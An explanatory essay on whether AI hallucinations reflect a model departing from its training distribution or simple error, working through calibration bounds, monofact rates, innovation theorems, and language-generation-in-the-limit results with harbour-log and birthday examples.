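# Do AI hallucinations show a model leaving its training distribution, or only making errors?

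## What a hallucination is, and what leaving the training distribution can mean

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that looks plausible but is false or matches nothing real, such as a wrong birthday for a living person, a citation to a paper nobody wrote, or an image of a hand with six fingers. Both language models and image generators produce them. The common view is that a hallucination is only a mistake. Some people who build and study these systems think it is also a sign that the model has begun to move beyond its training data. They reason that a model that only repeated its data could not invent anything, and that new ideas would also have to come from beyond the data.

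Whether that inference holds depends on what "beyond" means, and people use the word for several different things.

### How a model comes by its probabilities

A generative model is a program that gives probabilities to possible texts, images or other objects and produces new ones by drawing from those probabilities. A language model does this piece by piece. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

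P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

At the start these probabilities are random. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous collection of examples, the *corpus*, and adjust its internal numbers step by step so that the words that come next get a higher probability. The model also gets better at predicting texts that resemble those in the corpus but aren't in it. Developers intend this, because a model that could only recite the corpus would do little more than store it.

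The corpus is a finite sample of what people could have written in encyclopedia articles, news stories and forum posts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, formalize this idea, following earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. A *source distribution* gives every possible statement a probability, and the corpus consists of repeated draws from it. The statements with a probability above zero form the *support* of the distribution. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the statements missing from the corpus. Nobody can observe the source distribution directly, and many different sources could have produced the same corpus. Pretraining is an attempt to estimate the source from the sample.

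In *post-training*, developers adjust the pretrained model further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They often want to reduce hallucinations, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage can perpetuate them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits it doesn't know. Developers tune their models to do well on these tests, which encourages guessing.

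### Two borrowed words

In psychology, a hallucination is the perception of something that is not there, such as a sight or sound. Computer vision researchers adopted the word early, as a positive term for filling in plausible detail in a blurred picture of a face. In language research, it became the name of a fault. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how that meaning has changed. In machine translation, the word meant a translation unrelated to the original text. In summarisation, it meant any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. With general-purpose chatbots, it came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong.

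Liu and colleagues conclude that every definition of hallucination compares the output with some reference "world", and that evaluators should state which one they use. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is wrong if the reference is the passage, but right if it is the world outside the passage.

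The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) measures invented content against the model's training data, and Kalai and colleagues mention a common definition of hallucinations as outputs not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If hallucinations are defined this way, they all depart from the training data by definition. Testing whether they show a model leaving its training distribution therefore requires defining them by falsehood and treating their relation to the training data separately.

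"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory, where it means filling a gap in recollection with something false. Sui, Duede and colleagues, in *Confabulation*, use the word interchangeably with "hallucination", as most writers on AI do. Von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, argues that "hallucination" is a category error because the term belongs to conscious perception, and that "confabulation" is no better because it suggests either lying or a cognitive disorder.

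Oliver Bown, a researcher on computational creativity, raises a different objection in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. He argues that the word "hallucination" implies that the model has access to the facts the rest of the time. But a language model by itself does not check its output against anything external, so one might as well call everything it produces a hallucination. If the same operation produces both true and false sentences, a false one need not mean that the model was in a special state.

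### Four things called divergence

A small invented example helps distinguish the meanings of "beyond the training data". A harbour clerk logs what three boats land on each of five days. The log has fifteen entries of the form "The Heron landed cod on Monday", and the catch is always cod, herring or crab. Somebody copies out ten entries and trains a small model on them. Those ten sentences are the corpus, and a dash marks each omitted entry.

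| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | cod | cod | – | herring | crab |
| Plover | cod | – | herring | herring | – |
| Curlew | – | crab | crab | – | cod |

If the log is the source distribution and each entry has a probability of one fifteenth, the missing mass is five fifteenths, or a third. One entry is also wrong, because the Heron landed cod on Thursday and the clerk wrote "herring" by mistake.

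If the model produces "The Plover landed cod on Tuesday", and the log has exactly that entry, the sentence is *new to the corpus* but true, and as typical of its source as anything the model saw in training. If the model produces "The Heron landed herring on Thursday", the sentence is false, but it faithfully copies one in the corpus. Real corpora contain many such errors. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which checked about 150,000 outputs from 14 language models, separates errors that probably stem from wrong knowledge in the training data from misremembered training data and from fabrication.

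Being *outside the source distribution* is a stronger condition, and it depends on how broadly we define the source. Suppose the model writes "The Curlew landed crab on Monday" when the log lists cod. The sentence has probability zero under this week's log, but it is ordinary among everything the clerk might write in a year of such weeks, because the Curlew often lands crab. "The Curlew landed violins on Monday" is outside the source under both definitions. "The Heron landed cod on Thursday" is also outside this week's log, even though it is true.

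Bown gives a real case that resembles the Curlew's crab. Asked to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the", GPT-4 answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The second half is the title of a different academic paper on a related subject. The false citation is built from stock parts and looks just like the titles academics write.

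*Unfamiliar input* refers only to the question, so the answer can still be ordinary. If somebody asks the harbour model about the Gannet, a boat that appears nowhere in its ten sentences, it will probably reply that the Gannet landed cod, which is the most ordinary sentence it could produce.

Finally, *model shift* is a change in the model's own probabilities away from those it learned in pretraining. Suppose the harbourmaster retrains the model to reply "not recorded" wherever the corpus has a gap. The clerk never wrote that phrase, so the model has moved well away from what it learned in pretraining, yet it now produces fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is a hopeless estimate of how people write. A model that only recites an error-free corpus also makes no errors, but it fails as an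 estimate because it never produces anything the corpus lacks.

A recent theorem by Das and Srivastava concerns only newness to the corpus, the weakest of the four meanings and one that any useful model satisfies routinely. They define *innovation* as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its corpus. Under their assumptions, hallucination implies innovation, and innovation implies hallucination with high probability. This doesn't prove that inventing falsehoods and going beyond the data are the same thing, because the result depends on how they define a "fact" and on what they assume about unseen statements. In their framework a fact is whatever lies in the support of the source distribution, so the clerk's slip would count as a fact, and every hallucination lies outside the source by definition. They also assume that facts are rare among possible statements and that, given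 the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. A model therefore has no pattern to learn that would make its guesses about unseen statements better than chance.

### Who reads hallucination as departure, and who as error

Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Microsoft's search engine Bing, gave an early and blunt version of the view that hallucinations show a model leaving its training distribution. In a remark quoted by Willison (2023), he said "Hallucinations = creativity". He explained that Bing's chatbot tries to pick the most probable continuation of a text, and that this is sometimes one people have never produced. Developers can suppress this, he added, but the result is "super-boring". A system that picks the most probable continuation is doing what it learned to do, so Parakhin is describing text that is new to the corpus, not a shift in the model.

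Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case in 2023. Bown reports him as claiming that hallucinations were a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, cite Altman in support of their own view that hallucinations may be a source of creativity. They compare hallucinations to Copernicus's sun-centred model, which contemporaries dismissed as a factual error, and to Fleming's discovery of penicillin through an experiment that went wrong. Both analogies are weak. Copernicus's central claim was true, whereas a hallucinated citation is false but people believe it. Fleming's accident led to a discovery only because he recognised its value. Jiang and colleagues describe research on the link between hallucination and creativity as still limited.

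*From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, a paper by Khaliq on an internet forum, is the most thorough statement of the view that hallucinations can be extrapolations. It lists the language models GPT, Grok and Claude as its authors and Khaliq as the coordinator of data collection. It argues that a model recombines what it knows when it has plenty of data on a subject, and infers what research ought to exist when data are sparse. On this account, a false citation would often be a hypothesis reached by "abductive extrapolation", which means reasoning from a known structure to something unobserved that would fit it.

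Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as errors that "need not be mysterious". They argue that producing only valid sentences is at least as hard as telling valid sentences from invalid ones. Where the data contain no pattern that separates the two, a model will make errors in classifying sentences and therefore also in producing them. This argument doesn't require the model to leave its training distribution. Bown reaches a similar conclusion from the study of creativity, describing creative work as a search in which one process generates candidates and another evaluates them. On this account, language models are strong generators, but the user still has to make the final evaluation. People, by contrast, can imagine things freely without mistaking them for facts.

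Another argument comes from research on open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new and interesting things. Making something new requires knowing what already exists. A system that confuses the real with the unreal will therefore also present old ideas as new ones, as language models often do when users ask for original recipes or inventions. If so, false facts and false novelties come from the same weakness, and truly fixing hallucination should make a model more creative. Parakhin's remark implies the opposite, that a model that hallucinates less will be duller. An experiment could test which prediction is right.

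Both camps appeal to creativity, so its definition matters. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, give the standard definition, that a creative work is original or novel and also effective or valuable. They note that the creativity theorist Mark Runco wants to add authenticity and intent. Falsehood helps meet neither of the standard conditions. Bown recalls a supermarket's recipe app that proposed an "aromatic water mix" which would have given off chlorine gas. The recipe may well have been novel, but it had no value as a drink. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, allow for a grey zone in fiction and brainstorming, where people may value an invented detail, but they insist that hallucination violates accuracy and creativity as such does not.

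A model can also produce something new without leaving its distribution. Some of the corpus was written by scientists, novelists and engineers who keep having new ideas, so the process behind it gives some probability to ideas nobody has had yet. A model that captured this process perfectly would produce new ideas too. For example, *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, in Communications of the ACM, considers the request to "draw like Dürer". It counts a picture in some other style as a hallucination, but not an exact copy of a Dürer. Most users would hope for a new picture in Dürer's manner, which would be absent from the corpus but well inside the source distribution.

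Some findings don't fully support either view. In *Beyond Noise* (2026), researchers asked language models to invent scientific concepts, collected 32,400 of them in three technical fields, and had people judge a sample. They sorted the unverifiable results into "creative synthesis" and "groundless fabrication", and put the share of creative synthesis at 4.7%. This is evidence against treating all unverifiable output as noise. But the models had been told to invent, and a concept that nobody can verify yet is different from a false statement, so the study is weak evidence about errors such as an invented birthday.

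### What would count as evidence

A hallucination is evidence of departure only if hallucinations are more probable when a model has departed than when it has not. Write H for a false output and D for departure in one stated sense. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(H | D) / P(H | not D)

and by Bayes' rule the odds of departure after seeing a hallucination are the odds beforehand multiplied by this number. A ratio above 1 supports departure. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio below 1 counts against departure. Advocates of the departure reading tend to argue about the numerator: models that stray make things up. The denominator matters just as much, and the proof by Kalai and Vempala that well-calibrated models must hallucinate suggests that it is not small.

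In the harbour model, the answer depends on what D means. Suppose D means that a sentence is new to the corpus. If the model fills each gap by picking one of the three catches at random, two thirds of its new sentences are false. One in ten of its copied sentences is false, because of the clerk's slip. The ratio of these rates is 0.67 / 0.10, or about 6.7, so a false sentence is decent evidence that the model did not copy it.

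Now let D mean that the harbourmaster has retrained the model to reply "not recorded" instead of guessing. Suppose that before the retraining, two thirds of the outputs were copies and one third were guesses, in keeping with the missing mass. The share of false outputs was then 2/3 × 1/10 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 29%. After the retraining, only the errors in the copies remain, and the share falls to about 7%. The ratio of the second share to the first is about 0.23, so a false sentence is now evidence that the model has not shifted. Retraining that rewarded bold guesses would raise the ratio.

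The departure reading is nearly trivial if it means only that hallucinated sentences are new. To be interesting, it has to claim a high ratio for something stronger, such as a shift in the model or an ability to produce valuable new ideas. The two readings then predict different things.

| What one can check | Departure reading predicts | Error reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A model fresh from pretraining | Few hallucinations | Many, wherever the corpus leaves out facts that follow no pattern |
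| The same model after training has moved its probabilities | More hallucinations, the further it has moved | More or fewer, depending on what the training rewarded |
| The false outputs themselves | Unusual for the source | Ordinary for the source: common dates, stock names, familiar phrases |
| Falsehoods and valuable new ideas | They rise and fall together | Either can occur without the other |
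| Questions on subjects with little data | More hallucinations | More hallucinations |

Much of the evidence for departure comes from the last row, but it cannot show which reading is correct. Khaliq compared essays that models wrote about predictive coding, a theory of the brain with thousands of papers behind it, with essays about grokking, a sudden late improvement in the training of neural networks that had about five foundational papers. In two sober reviews of predictive coding, every citation was genuine. In three sober reviews of grokking, the genuine share was 100%, 71% and 33%, and in the one speculative essay on grokking it was 56%. Eight essays are too few to establish much, and the paper is inconsistent about what counts as an extrapolated citation, first describing it as plausible and consistent with its field, and later as "novel or implausible". Even a large and careful version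 of the study would not settle the question, because a model will invent more papers where few exist whether it is theorising about missing research or does not know the literature and fills in the form of a citation anyway.

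## Invented birthdays and the statistics of unseen facts

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and year.

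A birthday is a good test case because no rule links a person's name to a date. A person or model that has never come across Kalai's birthday can only guess it. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, which can encourage guessing, so its three answers only illustrate the problem. The theory behind the test concerns models that have only been pretrained. It predicts how often they should invent such facts and explains the inventions by how well the models imitate their training data.

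### A hundred birthdays

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes the idealised world that Das and Srivastava later adopted. The training corpus consists of n independent draws from a distribution p over a finite set of statements. The facts are the statements with nonzero probability under p, so the corpus contains no falsehoods. The trained model is a second distribution, g, over the same set, and it generates statements without a prompt.

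These simplifications make the task easier for the model, because it has no errors to copy and is asked no unfamiliar questions. Any falsehoods it still produces must have another cause.

Suppose that 100 people have one birthday each, that the source mentions them all equally often, and that the corpus gives the birthdays of 80. The missing mass is then 20%. A model that mentions people at the true rates speaks of the other 20 a fifth of the time (it may have met their names in other texts). It has no reason to prefer one date to another, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days and is wrong in 364 of 365 such statements. Its hallucination rate is

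0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 0.1995

or about 19.95%. Across all 36,500 possible pairings of a person with a date, the model's probabilities look like this:

| Statements | Number | True ones | Model's probability for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdays in the corpus | 80 | 80 | 1/100 | 80% |
| Possible birthdays of the other 20 people | 7,300 | 20 | 1/36,500 | 20% |
| Wrong birthdays of the 80 people | 29,120 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

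This model is perfectly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which means that for every group of statements to which the model gives the same probability, the source's average probability equals the model's. In the middle row, the source gives 1/100 to each of the 20 true statements and zero to the other 7,280. The average is 0.20 divided by 7,300, or 1/36,500, which is also the probability the model gives each statement. The model cannot distinguish the 20 true statements from the rest, but it gives the group the same total probability as the source does.

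Calibration is a modest requirement, because a model that gave all 36,500 statements the same probability would also be calibrated, yet would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Kalai and Vempala compare such a model to a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day.

The model could avoid all falsehoods by reciting the 80 birthdays it has seen and never mentioning the other 20 people. It would then give each known birthday a probability of 1/80, where the source gives 1/100. Kalai and Vempala define *miscalibration* as half the sum of the gaps between the model's probabilities and the source's group averages. The reciting model's miscalibration is 20%, equal to the missing mass.

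### The bound

The general argument has the same shape as the example. A calibrated model has to give the unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the source gives them, which is the missing mass. Very few unseen statements are true, and nothing in the corpus marks them out. Nearly all of that probability therefore lands on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

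hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here MF is the *monofact rate*, the share of the n statements in the corpus that occur exactly once. The number s is defined so that there are at least e^s falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms allow for chance. For a corpus of a million statements and 99% confidence, the final term is only 0.6 percentage points.

The monofact rate estimates the missing mass, which nobody can observe. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because a statement with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding over all statements gives the expected monofact rate, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. In the birthday world, a corpus of 160 randomly drawn statements would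 cover about 80 of the 100 people on average, and about 32 people would appear exactly once. Dividing 32 by 160 gives 20%, which matches the missing mass from the 20 or so people the corpus leaves out.

The estimate is reliable only if the draws are independent. In the harbour model, somebody copied out ten different log entries, so each one occurs once and the estimated missing mass would be 100%, when the true figure is a third. Developers remove duplicates from real corpora, which also inflates the estimate.

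Kalai and Vempala apply the bound to statements about who ate what, where, when and why, such as a post about someone's tuna sandwich last Tuesday. If half of such posts occur only once in the corpus, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it produces. Most references to articles, by contrast, occur many times in a large corpus, because authors, institutions and indexes all list the same article. The missing mass is therefore small, and the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent citations. Models are notorious for inventing them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles. So an invented citation can have a different cause from an invented birthday.

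Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They trained these models on film facts, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how many facts occurred only once. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

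They then trained four small language models on synthetic biographies. In one run, they deliberately worsened the calibration of one model, T5-Small, by repeating a random 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, although the monofact rate had not changed. Miao and Kearns explain that the repetition concentrates the model's probability on facts it has learned well, so its output falls less often in the uncertain region where true and false statements look alike. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

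In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition raised the hallucination rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8 to 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not guarantee that it will.

### Producing statements and judging them

The original bound is weaker than it looks for birthdays. Each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so at 99% confidence the term 3e^(−s)/δ comes to 82 percentage points, which makes the bound uninformative. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues closed this gap with a different argument, which also covers models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

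They imagine a test in which the model has to judge whether statements are valid. Half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the source, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The model need not answer in words. One simply looks up the probability it gives a statement and counts this as a "yes" if it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The model's errors in judging then set a floor under its errors in producing:

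error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − gap

|V| is the number of valid statements. The gap is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to the statements that pass the threshold, so it measures miscalibration at a single point.

The birthday world has 100 valid statements and 36,400 falsehoods, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The 80 known birthdays are above it. The 20 unseen true birthdays each have a probability of 1/36,500, which is just below it, so the model wrongly rejects them. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, and no falsehood is above the threshold, so the error on the whole test is 10%. The gap is zero because the model and the source both give the 80 known birthdays a total probability of 80%. The floor is therefore 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or about 19.7%, just under the true rate of 19.95%.

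The floor matters only if pretraining makes the gap small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument that it does. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor and rescale the rest so that the total stays at one. If this brought the model closer to the data, training would not be finished, because training consists of making such improvements. Once no factor helps, the gap is zero. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI's measurements fit the argument, since GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

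Kalai and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the error rate for questions whose answers follow no pattern. Call a question a *singleton* if exactly one training example answers it. For birthdays, with 99% probability, the error rate is at least the share of singletons minus the sum of 2/364, the calibration gap and a sampling term. The sampling term is 12 percentage points for a million training examples but only half a point for a billion. A calibrated model can have an error rate as low as 364/365 of the singleton share, plus a small sampling term. If 20% of the birthdays in a very large corpus occur only once, a calibrated model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, but need not do much worse.

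### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava show that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, giving up calibration lets a model avoid falsehoods only if the model also stops saying anything new. Innovation, written g(U), is the probability that the model gives to the set U of unseen statements, and the model *innovates* if g(U) > 0.

One direction follows directly from the corpus containing only facts. Every falsehood is then an unseen statement, so a model that gives any probability to a falsehood innovates. For the other direction, suppose that the world contains at most K facts and that, given the corpus, every unseen statement has the same probability q of being true.

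- A model that innovates gives a positive probability to at least one unseen statement. Call it y.
- The expected number of unseen facts is |U| × q. It cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|.
- The statement y is therefore false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, and whenever it is false, the model gives some probability to a falsehood.

With the birthday numbers, K is 100 and |U| is 36,420, so an innovating model hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.7%.

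"Hallucinates" here means only that the model gives some falsehood a probability above zero, however tiny. Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that this holds for any model that gives every string a positive probability, as most language models do. The rate matters more, and Das and Srivastava prove that, again with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U)/(K + 1)

The argument is that a model must "scatter or spike" the probability g(U) that it gives to unseen statements. If it scatters this probability, so that no unseen statement gets more than g(U)/(K + 1), then the unseen facts, of which there are at most K, get at most K/(K + 1) of it, and the rest goes to falsehoods. If it puts a spike of probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

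In the birthday world this floor is only 0.2%, about a hundredth of the actual rate. Das and Srivastava have another bound that is tighter but holds with less confidence. It puts the rate at 18.9% or more with 95% confidence. A larger corpus can lower either bound only by changing the model's innovation rate or the ratio of facts to unseen statements.

To test whether the link holds outside the idealised world, Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews. An n-gram model chooses each word based on the n − 1 words before it, and they used every n from 2 to 7. The innovation rate was the share of outputs absent from the reviews. For the hallucination rate, they used five judges, each deciding whether an output could be a review. The researchers acted as one judge, labelling about 900 outputs, and the other four were large language models. For every judge, the hallucination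 rate closely followed the innovation rate.

The experiment provides little evidence about plausible falsehoods. A review can be false and still be a good review, so the judges were in effect checking whether the text made sense. Short-range n-gram models often produce gibberish when they stop copying, and this alone would make the two rates rise and fall together. In a separate test on Miao and Kearns's biographical data, where truth has a clear meaning, Das and Srivastava found that the two rates were exactly equal. But those biographies contain almost no structure to learn, and Das and Srivastava acknowledge that one might have expected the result.

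### What a false birthday is evidence of

Every false birthday in the idealised world is new to the corpus. It is also outside the source distribution, but only because the framework defines a falsehood that way. A broader source would include every birthday the 20 people might have had, with each date equally likely, so the false birthdays are ordinary in the same way as the Curlew's crab in the harbour log.

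The calibrated model produces false birthdays 19.95% of the time because it keeps mentioning people at the rates at which the source mentions them, whether or not it has seen their birthdays. Neither an unfamiliar input nor a model shift is involved. The model that recites the 80 known birthdays never produces a false one, although it has moved 20% of its probability away from what the source calls for. Of these two models, only the one that stayed with its source could have produced a given false birthday. The same reasoning applies less strongly to Miao and Kearns's T5-Small. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40% after the repetition, so the likelihood ratio for that shift is about 0.6. For late repetition in the GPT-2 models the ratio is above 1, so the direction of a shift matters as much as its size.

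Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models should not hallucinate after their later training, and so should be poorly calibrated. A reliable model has left its training distribution, as the harbour model did when it learned to reply "not recorded". The theorems therefore don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator, programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

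For facts that follow no pattern, this is good evidence against the view that hallucinations show a model leaving its training distribution. It is weaker evidence about invented scientific hypotheses or new designs, because the framework's most important assumption may not hold for them.

### When some unseen statements are likelier than others

The assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which isn't exactly right even for birthdays. If the corpus gives someone's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false for that person, but any date is possible for the 20 people whose birthdays are missing. A statement about one of those 20 is therefore about five times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. Kalai and Vempala allow for such differences with a factor r, which is about 5 here, as do Das and Srivastava. Including this factor lowers the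 guaranteed 99.7% to 98.6% in the birthday world, so the assumption is close enough.

The statistical argument about unseen facts does not apply to arithmetic. A model can get 572 < 120,523 right without having seen that statement, because it can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples. The rule determines which unseen comparisons are true and which are false. Kalai and Vempala exclude such *systematic* facts from their theorem and see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about them.

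Models still make mistakes on questions that a rule would settle. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 each time. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two had similar training data, missing information cannot be the cause, and Kalai and colleagues blame a poor model. Part of the difficulty is that language models receive a word in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letter by letter. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but it cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training data.

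Most of science lies somewhere between birthdays and arithmetic. The known chemical compounds do not settle which new ones are stable, but they make some candidates more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave a model practically no chance of discovering anything, because a new truth is always lost among falsehoods that look equally good. They therefore add a *frontier* of candidate statements. Given the corpus, each candidate has a probability of being true that lies between two limits, α and β, both above zero and below one. If γ is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the model produces each candidate, then

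expected discoveries / expected hallucinations on the frontier = γ/(1 − γ)

When γ is one half, a model would average one discovery for every hallucination. For birthdays, where γ is 1/365, it would average one lucky guess for every 364 false ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that models that discover must also hallucinate at a proportional rate. This follows from their definitions, which exclude the other cases. They class a statement as "obvious" if the corpus already determines that it is true, however hard it is to find. They mention the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that a mathematician found in 2026 with the help of an AI model. It would count as obvious by this standard because the rules of algebra settle whether a counterexample is correct. This rate of hallucination also applies to what a model generates before anybody checks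 it, so it does not limit the errors that remain after checking.

Their experiments are more informative. In materials science, they trained two openly available models to propose a chemical formula from a set of elements, the desired properties and a partial description of the crystal. The training data came from a November 2024 snapshot of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. They counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it occurred once in the training set, and they varied the share of monofacts from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. Both models found more of the test formulas as the share of monofacts rose. The same held when the models proposed changes to DNA sequences to produce a desired pattern of gene activity.

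A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, and that alone might explain the result. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. For one of the two models, they also tested materials held out from the same snapshot as the training data, and both discoveries and hallucinations rose with the monofact rate.

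The departure reading predicts that falsehoods and valuable new ideas rise together, and in this test they did. But the test materials came from the same source as the training materials, and both rose because of the make-up of the corpus. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained a model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration worsened as the share of monofacts grew, and discoveries no longer rose with that share. At high monofact rates, the better-calibrated model that had seen each example once made the most discoveries. This suggests that estimating its source well can lead a model to both new discoveries and false candidates. The hallucination figures are probably too high, because a material that met all the requirements would have counted as false unless its formula exactly matched the one in the database.

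### Error and breadth

In a separate line of theory that does not use probabilities, researchers study whether a learner can keep producing new and correct statements from examples alone. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the model in 2024 as *language generation in the limit*. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a collection that the learner knows, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a string the opponent has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the chosen language.

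Suppose, for example, that each language is the set of multiples of some whole number, and the opponent reveals 12, 18 and 30. The learner can't tell whether the language is the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. It can still safely answer 24, which belongs to all four. Answering 9 is riskier, because 9 belongs to the multiples of 3 but not to the multiples of 6.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a learner can keep producing new strings forever and make only finitely many errors. The result was surprising because earlier work had shown that identifying the chosen language is often impossible. Das and Srivastava's theorem does not contradict it, because that theorem assumes the learner cannot tell unseen statements apart. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, the learner can use the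 known collection of languages to do so. Given 12, 18 and 30, it can be certain that 24 belongs to the language, but not that 9 does.

This safety may reduce the learner's *breadth*, the share of the language that it ever produces. If the language is the multiples of 3, a learner that produces only multiples of 6 makes no errors but misses half of the correct answers. For some collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method produces a vanishingly small part of the language. Kalai and colleagues summarise related work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. However, Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a method that covers at least half of the language for every countable collection. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first.

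Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied whether a learner can cover more if it is allowed more errors. Their learner may keep making errors forever, as long as they stay below a fixed share of its outputs in the long run. This helps with some collections of languages. For every error rate above zero, they constructed a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. With another of their collections, a learner can generate correct strings with only finitely many errors, but it covers a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination increases that share.

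They also combined the two limits. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, there is a collection of languages that a learner can handle at exactly those values. The learner cannot lower its error rate by covering less or cover more by making more errors. This counts against a general law that tolerating falsehood always increases variety. The constructions are artificial, however, and use uncountable collections. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result applies to them. Errors can eventually stop, though the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes.

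## Questions about people and concepts a model does not know

People often ask language models about a person, a protein or an idea on which the models have little or no data, and the models often give false answers. These answers are the most intuitive evidence for the departure reading, because the questions lie outside the training data. But the answers can still be ordinary, like the harbour model's probable reply that the Gannet landed cod.

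### The best guess without reading the question

A small calculation shows why cod is a sensible reply. Developers train a language model by reducing its *loss*. For each word in the corpus, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Of the ten catches in the harbour corpus, four are cod, three are herring and three are crab. Suppose a model had to give the same probabilities in every sentence, whatever the boat or the day. Its average loss would be

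−(0.4 × ln p(cod) + 0.3 × ln p(herring) + 0.3 × ln p(crab))

| Fixed guess for cod, herring and crab | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 2.77 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.47 |
| One third each | 1.099 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.089 |

No fixed guess does better than the last row, which repeats the shares in the corpus. If p is those shares and q is any other guess, the extra loss from using q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the three catches, which is always above zero.

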